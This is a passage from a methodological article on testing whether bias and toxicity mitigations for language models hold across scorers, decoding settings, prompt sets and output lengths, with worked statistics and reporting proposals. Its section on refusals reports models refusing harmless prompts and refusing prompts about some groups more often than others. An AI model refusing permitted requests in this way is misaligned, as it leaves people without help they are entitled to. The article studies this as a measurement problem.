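If the share of toxic texts the scorer catches (s) and the share of non-toxic texts it wrongly flags (f) are the same for both groups, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by (s − f). Suppose the scorer flags no non-toxic texts and catches 90% of toxic texts when they are short and 60% when they are long. If a technique narrows the true gap from 10 points to 4 at both lengths, the measured gap falls from 9 points to 3.6 in short texts and from 6 to 2.4 in long ones. The measured reduction is therefore 5.4 points in short texts and 3.6 in long ones, even though the technique removes 60% of the gap at both lengths.

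Scorer errors that differ between groups are more serious, because they leave a measured gap even when a mitigation makes the true rates equal. Suppose the scorer catches every toxic text but wrongly flags 3% of harmless texts about group A and 1% of those about group B. If the true rates of toxic text are 3% and 1%, the measured rates are 5.9% and 2.0%. A mitigation that brings both true rates to 1% still leaves measured rates of 4.0% and 2.0%, so it appears to remove only about half of the gap. On prompts that use people's names instead of group labels, the same scorer might make no such errors, and the same mitigation would appear to remove the whole gap. The mitigation would then seem to generalise badly, even though only the scorer's errors had changed.

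Human ratings can expose measurement errors. *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets* (2021) added them because of such errors, and its raters didn't know which model had written each text.

Rescoring can show whether an update to Perspective explains a difference between two experiments. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) rescores the same texts and compares the results with the published ones, so any difference must come from the scorer. *Whispering Experts* (2024) avoids this problem by using a separate classifier.

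### Worst-of-k scores and small counts

The number of continuations per prompt, k, can distort a gap just as length can. The share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation follows the per-token formula, with texts in place of tokens. If 3% of texts about one group and 2% about another are toxic, the ratio is 1.5 with k = 1. With k = 25, the shares of prompts with at least one toxic text are 53.3% and 39.7%, and the ratio falls to 1.34. With k = 800, both shares are practically 100%, so the gap disappears.

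The number of continuations sampled per prompt, k, can vary widely even within one paper. *Aya Model* sampled 25 for each web-text prompt and 800 for each of 28 prompts about identity groups. On the web-text prompts, the model had an average 8% chance of producing at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts. If every continuation carried the same independent risk, that chance would rise to 93% in 800 attempts. The paper warned that the results of the two tests weren't comparable and repeated the identity test with k = 25.

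Changing how many of the most toxic continuations are counted can change a ratio even when k stays fixed. Akyürek and colleagues' ratio for Hispanic and European Americans fell from 1.32 to 1.05 when the ten most toxic of 20 continuations were counted instead of only the most toxic one. The continuations were the same, so the whole change came from how they were summarised.

Toxicity scores also can't exceed 1, so with enough samples the highest scores for both groups will be close to 1, however much the scores of their typical texts differ. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) used Detoxify to score a Mistral model's continuations. Of the top 1% of scores, 14% were above 0.9.

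Ratios have the opposite problem, since they become unstable when toxic texts are rare, as in the 18-fold difference between texts about Sikhism and Hinduism. For rare events, the standard error of a ratio's natural logarithm is roughly

√(1/x + 1/y)

where x and y are the numbers of toxic texts about the two groups. With 400 and 200 toxic texts, the ratio is 2 and its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.7 to 2.4. With 4 and 2, the ratio is still 2 but the interval runs from 0.4 to 11. A technique that works well makes toxic texts rare for everyone, so the more it succeeds, the less a ratio can show about the remaining inequality.

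Reporting the gap as an absolute value biases it upward in small samples. Suppose both groups have a true toxicity rate of 2.5% and a researcher scores 500 texts about each. The absolute difference between the measured rates will average about 0.8 percentage points, even though the true difference is zero. A setting with fewer texts can therefore seem to have a wider gap.

### Refusals are missing data

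An instruction-tuned model can refuse to answer, and researchers must then score the refusal, put it in a separate category, or exclude it. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) tested these choices on three small models in *Refusal Is Not Scored*. The prompts described Americans and North Koreans with various mental health conditions. One set asked how the model would feel about situations such as renting the person a room, and the other asked what action to take.

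Only Llama 3.1 8B refused. On the questions about feelings, it refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. On the questions about action, it refused 58 of 60 and 33 of 60. A toxicity classifier, toxic-bert, flagged none of the 154 refusals. On Bias-Lexicon, a list of biased terms, texts about North Koreans averaged 2.16 times the score of texts about Americans when Kashif and colleagues left out refusals to the questions about feelings, and 1.95 times when they included them. Counting refusals therefore made North Koreans look better treated, even though the model refused more prompts about them.

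One word list, HurtLex, seemed to detect the inequality, but only because it contains the word "can", which its software found in "I can't".

Excluding refusals can leave too few texts to estimate a rate. On the questions about action, only two of Llama's texts about North Koreans remain, compared with 27 about Americans. The remaining texts are also not a random sample, because models may refuse the requests most likely to produce hostile answers. If a researcher tests an untreated model on all prompts but a mitigated model only on the prompts it answered, the two results come from different sets of prompts.

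Simple bounds show how much information is lost when a model refuses requests. Suppose a mitigated model refuses 20% of requests about a group, and 2% of its answers are toxic. It then gives toxic answers to 1.6% of all requests. If it had answered every request, the toxicity rate could have been anywhere from 1.6% to 21.6%, a range wider than most of the gaps that mitigations aim to close.

Refusals may still explain less of a difference in toxicity than researchers assume. On the insult requests, Zhang and colleagues measured an average toxicity of 0.334 for GPT-3.5 and 0.478 for GPT-4. They attributed the difference mainly to refusals by GPT-3.5, which answered 86% of the time. If its refusals scored zero, its answers averaged 0.334 / 0.86 = 0.388. Excluding the refusals would then remove only about 38% of the difference. The rest would need another explanation, unless GPT-3.5 refused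 the requests that would have produced its most toxic answers.

Harmless prompts can trigger refusals too. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports that Llama 3 8B refused 2.8% of BOLD's prompts, while Esiobu and colleagues found that only about 0.3% of the original LLaMA 7B's texts on BOLD were toxic. At rates like these, refusals would outnumber toxic texts by about nine to one, so how a study counts refusals could affect its results more than any change in toxicity. Refusal rates also vary by the group mentioned in the prompt. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, among religious groups, every model tested refused harmful prompts about Jews and Muslims most often and those about Taoists least often.

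This artefact doesn't affect every experiment. In their Qwen2.5 audit, Vladimirova and colleagues found that no group's refusal rate exceeded 0.125%, so refusals can't explain why the results changed with the prompts. But they warn that a mitigation can shift harm from biased text to unequal access, so that the toxicity gap narrows while one group gets fewer answers.

The rule for detecting refusals can change the result. Twenty of Llama's refusals about North Koreans used a curved apostrophe in "can't". A search for the straight apostrophe misses them, which lowers the measured ratio of refusal rates from 1.76 to 1.15.

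Degenerate text can also be rated harmless, as with A-INLP's strings of repeated compliments. Lahnala, Welch and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Toxic Degeneration with Empathetic Data*, retrained the expert model in DExperts on small sets of empathetic comments. With 7,500 comments that explored another person's feelings, 9.9% of prompts led to at least one toxic text among 25 generated, against 13.3% for the original DExperts, but perplexity rose from 32 to 75. With 30,000 comments, perplexity was lower (52) and toxicity was higher (11.9%). This pattern is a reason to read the texts before crediting the technique, though it doesn't prove that poor writing caused the lower toxicity.

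### How many texts it takes to see a difference

Suppose the true toxicity rates for two groups are 2% and 3%. With n independent texts about each group, the standard error of the measured difference is

√( (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.03 × 0.97) / n )

A difference counts as significant at the usual 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. To pass that mark in 80% of experiments (a power of 80%), the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors above it. So one percentage point must equal 2.80 standard errors, which gives

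n = 2.80² × (0.0196 + 0.0291) / 0.01² ≈ 3,800 texts per group

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives a general version of this formula for comparing two models.

Testing whether a mitigation generalises requires more. The effect at one setting combines four rates, for two groups with and without the mitigation. A change in the effect between two settings combines eight:

change = (untreated gap − mitigated gap at setting 1) − (untreated gap − mitigated gap at setting 2)

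Each rate adds sampling error, even when it is subtracted from another. If all eight rates are about 2% or 3%, the variance of the combined estimate is four times that of a simple difference between two groups. Detecting a one-point change therefore takes four times as many texts in each cell, or about 15,300, for a total of about 122,000 across the eight cells.

Larger changes need far fewer texts to detect, because the required number falls with the square of the change. A five-point change at the same base rates needs about 610 texts per cell. Higher base rates make changes harder to detect because they increase the variance. On the Regard templates, where roughly a fifth of LLaMA 7B's texts were negative, each rate has about seven times the variance.

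Small experiments can be misleading about rare, extreme texts. In Zhou's pilot with 2,000 prompts, disturbing a Qwen model's input seemed to change how quickly extreme toxicity scores tail off, by 0.28 on the relevant index. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was 0.009.

### Twenty continuations are not twenty independent texts

These calculations assume independent texts, but continuations of the same prompt resemble each other. Twenty continuations of "The man worked as" show a lot about that prompt and less about how the model writes about men in general. With m continuations per prompt and a correlation r between them, the number of texts needed grows by a factor of

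1 + (m − 1) · r

With 20 continuations per prompt and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.9. This raises the sample size for each group from 3,800 texts to about 11,000, which requires about 550 prompts.

More continuations can't make up for too few prompts. With ten Regard templates and the same correlation, even an unlimited number of continuations would provide no more information than 100 independent texts per group. Using the same templates for both groups and both models helps, because subtraction cancels template effects shared by all of them, though not a template's effect on only one group.

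Ignoring dependence between test questions can seriously understate the standard error. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller calculated a standard error of 0.44 when treating the questions as independent and 1.34 when grouping them by passage. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for these calculations, notes that two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

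The sampling method changes the noise too. At temperature 0, twenty continuations of a prompt are identical, so they count as one sample. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because this changes the behaviour under test and can increase the variation between prompts. In his example, a model's chance of answering "true" is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. At temperature 0, each chance becomes exactly 0 or 1, and the variance between questions rises from 1/12 to 1/4. A mitigation's effect could therefore be the same size at two temperatures but statistically significant at only one.

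Resampling whole prompts, a form of the bootstrap, accounts for this dependence. A researcher draws prompts at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original set, keeping all the continuations of each prompt together. In a test of mitigation, these include the continuations from both models and, where the prompts are shared, from both groups and settings. The researcher then recalculates the change in the effect and repeats the process thousands of times (Kashif and colleagues used 10,000 resamples). The middle 95% of the results form a 95% confidence interval. Rerunning the same prompts with new random seeds measures only the noise from sampling text, so it doesn't show whether other prompts would have given a different result.

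### A rule for reading results

A technique has failed at a setting if the mitigated model's gap there is at least as wide as the untreated model's, the result is precise enough to rule out chance, and it holds under a reasonable change of measure. If rescoring or recounting the same texts removes the apparent failure, it was an artefact of measurement.

| Pattern | Reading |
|---|---|
| The mitigated gap is wider than the untreated gap at the same setting, the interval for the effect excludes zero, and a second scorer or human readers agree | The technique did harm there |
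| The effect is clear at one setting, and at the other its interval is narrow and close to zero | The benefit didn't carry over |
| The gap changes with length, but the converted ratios or equal-sized windows don't | The measure moved |
| The change disappears when the same texts get a different summary or a corrected scorer | The measure moved |
| The mitigated gap stays the same and the untreated gap shrinks | The technique had less to remove |
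| The toxicity gap narrows while the gap in refusals widens | The harm may have moved to refusals |
| The effect is significant at one setting but not the other, and the interval for the change includes zero | Undecided |

A technique whose effect is significant at one setting but not at another can easily be mistaken for one that fails to generalise. Suppose it removes 1.0 point of bias at one setting and 0.6 at another, each with a standard error of 0.4. Only the first effect is significant, but the difference between them is 0.4 with a standard error of 0.57, which could easily arise by chance.

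UDDIA widened the gender gap in toxicity on prompts adapted from Wikipedia, and by this rule that is one of the clearest candidates for a real failure. However, Yang and colleagues used the same prompts in all five runs and only one toxicity scorer. Resampling the prompts and rescoring the existing texts with a second classifier would test the two main alternative explanations without generating new text.

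## How should a mitigation be tested and reported so that others can rely on it?

Readers can use a published mitigation effect only if they know which generation settings produced it and whether it held at others. Akyürek and colleagues want researchers to report bias at several settings, and Vladimirova and colleagues want them to disclose the choices behind any fairness claim. Morabito, Kabbara and Emami (2023), in *Debiasing should be Good and Bad*, want them to check that a technique works for the reason its designers give. None of these proposals includes a test at settings not used to tune the technique, so a full protocol has to add one.

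### A table instead of a single number

In the table that Akyürek and colleagues recommend, each row is a combination of prompt set, temperature and output length, and each column is a scoring tool, with one more column for human ratings of a subsample. Someone who proposes a mitigation fills in the whole table twice, or adds the percentage change to each cell. Their example covers untreated GPT-3. These are its ratios between women and men for regard and toxicity:

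| Prompt set | Temperature | Tokens | Regard | Toxicity, Detoxify | Toxicity, Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOLD | 1.0 | 10 | 1.03 | 1.83 | 0.85 |
| BOLD | 1.0 | 30 | 1.04 | 1.62 | 0.83 |
| BOLD | 0.6 | 10 | 1.01 | 1.60 | 0.84 |
| BOLD | 0.6 | 30 | 1.04 | 1.61 | 0.83 |
| HONEST templates | 1.0 | 10 | 0.99 | 1.22 | 1.30 |
| HONEST templates | 1.0 | 30 | 0.99 | 1.31 | 1.29 |
| HONEST templates | 0.6 | 10 | 1.02 | 1.46 | 1.41 |
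| HONEST templates | 0.6 | 30 | 0.98 | 1.88 | 1.36 |

At all four decoding settings on BOLD, Detoxify gives women the worse toxicity scores and Perspective gives men the worse scores. More results from one tool would not have exposed this disagreement, because it appears only when a second tool scores the same texts. *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?* (2025) reports that widely used evaluation methods also ranked the same models differently. Rankings of mitigation techniques may well depend on the evaluation method too.

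The table needs two changes before it can support a claim about a mitigation. First, it should report each ratio's distance from 1 on a logarithmic scale, because a percentage change doesn't show whether a ratio moved closer to parity. If a technique lowers both toxicity ratios in the top row by 10%, Detoxify's falls from 1.83 to 1.65, which is closer to parity, and Perspective's falls from 0.85 to 0.77, which is further away. Both cells would read "−10%". Second, the table needs margins of error. Without them, a reader can't tell whether the rise from 1.46 to 1.88 on the templates is more than noise.

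### What a Fairness Card discloses

A Fairness Card is a short standard form that accompanies a model, a product or a paper that claims improved fairness. Vladimirova and colleagues propose eight mandatory fields, four of which bear directly on generation settings:

- The evaluation protocol covers prompt families, paraphrases, swaps of one group for another, random seeds, samples per prompt, decoding settings and the treatment of refusals.
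- The metrics field names the exact scoring model or human rubric, and justifies any pass mark or fixes it in advance.
- The mitigation field lists each intervention, the new failures it may introduce and its cost to other abilities.
- The system field gives the version tested and any known differences between the base model and the product that people use.

The remaining fields cover intended use, the harms in scope, the groups compared and the plan for monitoring after release. A paper about one model needs only a simpler version of the card. A company has to describe its whole product, including filters and refusal policy. If it can't release its data, it should still disclose how it ran the test.

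Detailed disclosure makes errors easier to find. In the appendix to the Qwen2.5 audit, the text gives Muslim women the highest stereotype rate in HR memos, at 0.065, but the table beside it lists their rate as 0.010 and the highest as 0.040, for Muslim men. The discrepancy affects the result, because 0.065 would have failed the audit's 5% threshold and 0.040 passes. Vladimirova and colleagues released the outputs and the scoring code, so readers can check which figure is right. Others can also rescore released outputs with a new tool, which will be necessary for any study that relied on Perspective.

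A complete card can still describe a very narrow test. Vladimirova and colleagues include a sample card for an invented product, ToyChat-1.0, tested at a temperature of 0.7, a top-p of 0.95 and a limit of 256 tokens. If a developer filled in the same card for a mitigated model, readers would know how the mitigation worked at those settings, but not at other temperatures or output lengths. Vladimirova and colleagues ask for sensitivity to paraphrases and seeds, results for the worst-affected group and, where feasible, a check with another scorer, but they don't specifically call for varying temperature or output length.

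### Does the technique work for the stated reason?

Morabito and colleagues test a technique by reversing its instructions and checking whether its effect also reverses. Self-debiasing, for example, uses a line such as "The following text contains rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable language" to identify tokens to suppress. If the model responds to the line's meaning, replacing it with one about polite, respectful language should make the technique suppress politeness and leave the output more toxic. They also replace the description with random characters or a blank to see how much of the benefit comes from the mechanism alone.

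They ran self-debiasing on GPT-2 Large, and an instruction of their own, "Be positive, polite, respectful…", on GPT-3. The prompts were 1,200 especially toxic openings from RealToxicityPrompts. The figures are the share of texts that Perspective flagged, averaged over six attributes such as toxicity, threats and profanity:

| Version | Self-debiasing, GPT-2 Large | Instruction, GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
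| No mitigation | 22.2% | 11.9% |
| Original wording | 9.7% | 7.2% |
| Reversed wording | 13.0% | 32.6% |
| Random characters | 15.8% | 13.4% |
| Blank | 19.0% | 10.5% |

The instruction behaves as expected, since reversing it nearly triples the rate. Self-debiasing fails the test because a line about polite language produces 74% of the original benefit. Random characters produce 51%. Morabito and colleagues still pass self-debiasing on the random-character test because the original wording did better, so the percentages are more informative than the verdicts.

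A possible explanation is that self-debiasing penalises common tokens most heavily. After a hostile prompt, the most common next tokens are often hostile, so almost any added line that shifts the model's predictions could lead the technique to suppress some of those hostile tokens. If so, self-debiasing should help less on ordinary prompts. Esiobu and colleagues found mixed results on BOLD's mild prompts, where self-debiasing raised toxicity in BlenderBot 3 but lowered it in GPT-2 XL.

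Morabito and colleagues then repeat the checks on 1,200 randomly chosen prompts and call this domain transferability. They report in the text that self-debiasing passed but list it as a failure in their summary table. It fails by their definition, which requires a technique to pass the reversal test on both prompt sets. The instruction passed, but only because its reversed version made GPT-3 much more toxic. The original wording left the average rate unchanged at 0.06%, so there was almost no toxicity to remove on these prompts. Passing therefore shows that the model still responds to the wording on ordinary prompts, but not that the mitigation's benefit carries over to them.

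The comparison between the techniques is also confounded by a difference between models. The instruction failed the reversal test on GPT-2, and Morabito and colleagues could not run self-debiasing on GPT-3 because OpenAI did not release the probabilities that self-debiasing requires. They measured overall toxicity, not gaps between groups.

As they acknowledge, the check works only for techniques whose instructions have an opposite. Researchers could run similar controls for some other techniques, such as swapping the expert and anti-expert in DExperts or training DPO with the preferred and rejected answers exchanged. Removing a direction from a model's internal values has no obvious opposite, but removing a random direction would show how much of the effect comes merely from disturbing the model.

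### A protocol worked through

Suppose a developer tunes a mitigation on templates, at 100 tokens and a temperature of 0.7, and wants to know whether it works in other settings. The developer could test every combination of four output lengths (20, 100, 300 and 1,000 tokens), three temperatures (0.3, 0.7 and 1.0) and four prompt sets (templates, Wikipedia openings, story requests and job references). That makes 4 × 3 × 4 = 48 settings, or 96 test conditions when both the untreated and mitigated models are included.

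The developer should write down the settings, the scorers and the main measure before seeing any results, and keep some templates out of the tuning so that the technique is also tested on unfamiliar prompts in the tuned setting. Of the other 47 settings, 8 differ from the tuned one in one respect, 21 in two and 18 in all three. Results from the first group help to identify which change weakens the technique, while those from the last group are a better guide to how it would perform in a new product.

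With a base model and ordinary sampling, the test doesn't need separate texts for all 96 cells. The shorter texts can come from the start of the longer ones, so 24 sets of 1,000-token texts are enough. At 610 texts per group, the earlier estimate for detecting a five-point change when toxicity is rare, this reduces the total from about 117,000 texts to 29,000, before any allowance for similar continuations of the same prompt. The shortcut doesn't work for BiasFilter, which uses later text to decide which beginning to keep. It also doesn't suit instruction-tuned models, which fit their answers to the request and so need separate prompts that ask for short and long answers.

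The next table gives invented results at a temperature of 0.7. Each figure is the mitigation effect in percentage points, with a standard error of 1.0.

| Length | Templates | Wikipedia openings | Stories | Job references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 5.1 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| 100 tokens | 6.0 (tuned) | 3.4 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| 300 tokens | 5.2 | 2.9 | 1.6 | −1.2 |
| 1,000 tokens | 4.4 | 2.1 | 0.7 | −3.8 |

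A typical paper would report an effect of 6.0 points. Across the 15 settings not used for tuning, the median effect is 2.2 points, and 13 of the 15 estimates are positive. The worst estimate is −3.8 points, in long job references, where the technique widens the gap. The average over the 15 settings, 2.0 points, would not show this.

The worst of many estimates needs a wider margin of error than a single planned one. If a technique had no effect in any of 48 settings and the errors were independent, the lowest estimate would still average about 2.2 standard errors below zero, and the highest about 2.2 above. A simple correction for 48 comparisons widens each 95% interval from 1.96 standard errors either side to 3.28. The interval for long job references then runs from −7.1 to −0.5, so the harm there is probably real, but it remains unclear whether the −1.2 at 300 tokens reflects a real effect.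 Only four of the 13 positive estimates stay clearly above zero. Rerunning the worst setting with new prompts would give an estimate that isn't biased by having been selected as the worst.

By the same arithmetic, a developer who tried all 48 settings and published only the best result could easily show a "significant" benefit from a technique that does nothing.

A useful report would therefore give the number of settings where the effect is clearly positive, clearly negative or undecided. It would also give the median and range of the effect's size, and the result for the worst setting with its corrected interval. The full table should include both models' gaps and refusal rates. Two extra runs at the tuned setting, one with reversed instructions and one with nonsensical instructions, would add the check that Morabito and colleagues propose.

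### Choosing settings when the full grid is too costly

Akyürek and colleagues advise researchers to pick a plausible and representative subset of decoding settings for their application. Usage records are the natural place to start. In an August update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it runs all its safety evaluations at the lowest reasoning setting it deploys, to capture the vast majority of usage.

A small test should include both the most common settings and those where bias could do the most harm, since these aren't always the same. If 90% of requests in the invented example were for 100-token stories and 10% were for 1,000-token job references, the average effect weighted by usage would be 1.9 points in the technique's favour. Yet the technique makes the treatment of job applicants, who have the most at stake, less equal.

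The cheapest design changes one thing at a time from the tuned setting. It needs only 9 settings, but it misses combinations. In the Qwen2.5 audit, raising the temperature increased stereotyped stories about Muslim men and reduced stereotyped incident reports about them, so a test of temperature on stories alone would have given the wrong answer for reports. A better compromise uses 16 settings, a third of the grid, and assigns these temperatures:

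| Length | Templates | Wikipedia openings | Stories | Job references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 100 tokens | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 300 tokens | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 1,000 tokens | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

The design tests each combination of length and prompt set, length and temperature, and temperature and prompt set at least once. It can still miss a failure that requires a particular combination of all three, and it saves little when one long text can be used to test every length.

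Prompts should be chosen as carefully as temperatures. *Developing A Framework to Support Human Evaluation of Bias* (2025) notes that typical benchmarks use short contexts and fixed answers because these are easy to reproduce at scale, and adapts BBQ to a system that answers in free text. According to *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting* (2025), existing tests of generated text mostly rely on simple prompts built around controversial statements, and they treat a model that points out a bias as if it had shown one. Its method uses a language model to score how much bias each question draws out, then uses those scores to develop new questions. Such prompts are good for finding a worst case, but they would exaggerate how often ordinary users encounter bias, so they should only supplement a sample of real requests.

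### Objections to standard reports

Critics of standard forms worry that developers will fill them in as a formality, and that a tidy card will make a doubtful measure look authoritative. Vladimirova and colleagues reply that the card standardises disclosure without defining fairness, so it makes disagreements about groups and metrics visible. They concede that developers can choose prompts that give favourable results. To make this harder, they recommend keeping the same prompt families across versions and publishing uncertainty intervals and worst-group results.

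Fixed prompts make versions of a model comparable, but a developer can tune the model to those prompts. An outside evaluator with a private prompt set would be a stronger safeguard, and Vladimirova and colleagues accept that cards depend on independent scrutiny.

A card by itself doesn't make a model fairer, and some argue that the remedy is better data, training and deployment rules. But a change to the training data is also a mitigation, and without a controlled test its developer can't tell whether it reduced bias, changed the model's sensitivity to prompts or moved the harm into refusals. General safety training, which some hope will fix fairness as a side effect, needs the same test because it can improve the average while widening the gap between groups. UDDIA improved the average but widened the gap between texts in two dialects in GPT-2 Large, although it acts during generation and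 isn't safety training.

Another objection to general tests is that fairness depends on the application. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) accepts this premise and declines to prescribe outcomes, such as a rule that each group's selection rate must be at least 80% of any other group's. It recommends disclosure, along with evaluation under different design decisions and inputs, so that people who know the context can act later. This is a persuasive answer to the objection for generation settings. A shop that produces 100-token product descriptions at one fixed temperature doesn't need results for all 48 settings, but it does need to know whether anyone tested the mitigation at settings close to its own.

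Vladimirova and colleagues say they would consider a disclosure standard less urgent if large studies showed that fairness conclusions stay stable across prompts and decoding, that refusals create no systematic differences in access, and that reasonable scoring methods rank models consistently. Evaluation methods already disagree, which counts against the last condition. However, these conditions concern measured fairness in general, and a mitigation's effect could be stable even where the fairness gaps are not. Testing this would require large studies that record their settings, and those records are much of what the card would contain.

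### What the leading developers report

A system card that Anthropic published in June 2026 lists tests of political even-handedness, BBQ and election integrity. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, summarises the model's results on bias, integrity and other safeguards as broadly comparable to those of Claude Opus 5. Opus 5.5 was slightly more even-handed on political prompts, and its election results were slightly lower but within the margin of error. The summary gives no output lengths or sampling settings for these comparisons.

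The political test compares how deeply and carefully a model engages with opposing views. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) reports running it on six models with thousands of prompts. BBQ is more relevant to social groups, but it covers only nine social dimensions in a US context. The sample command for one ready-made version of BBQ specifies only the benchmark and the model, so anyone who uses it has to look up the default decoding settings to report them.

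For GPT-5.6, OpenAI lists only one test under "Bias Evaluations", called first-person fairness. The test measures whether ChatGPT treats users differently according to their names, not how it writes about groups. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* describes the original study, which covered two genders, four races and ethnicities, and 66 tasks in nine domains. The study used a broad range of prompts, but mainly in English and with common US names.

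OpenAI has also tested how the wording of prompts affects political bias. According to Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025), its researchers used 500 questions on 100 topics, with prompts ranging from "conservative charged" to "liberal charged", and found that more neutral prompts produced more neutral answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a caution, added on 9 September, that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". The caution is about alignment tests, but it applies equally to tests of bias.

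Vladimirova and colleagues surveyed developers' reports on their models and judged the evidence hard to compare because developers specify too little about their tests. They found that the Gemini 3 Pro model card emphasised safety and review processes, while Mistral's Mixtral report gave results on BBQ and BOLD. Google describes its model cards as simple, structured overviews. The surveyed reports predate the card for Gemini 4 Argon, which was updated on 13 October and was the newest Gemini 4 card in Google DeepMind's *Model cards* in late November 2026.

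Even with every setting stated, comparing Claude Opus 5.5 with its predecessor could not isolate the effect of a mitigation, because the two models differ in many other ways. Developers do sometimes test the same model with and without a mitigation. In its September 2026 report on Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, Anthropic found that the safety instructions in claude.ai's system prompt improved the model's behaviour. Running the bias tests with and without such instructions, at several lengths and temperatures, would measure a mitigation's effect directly.
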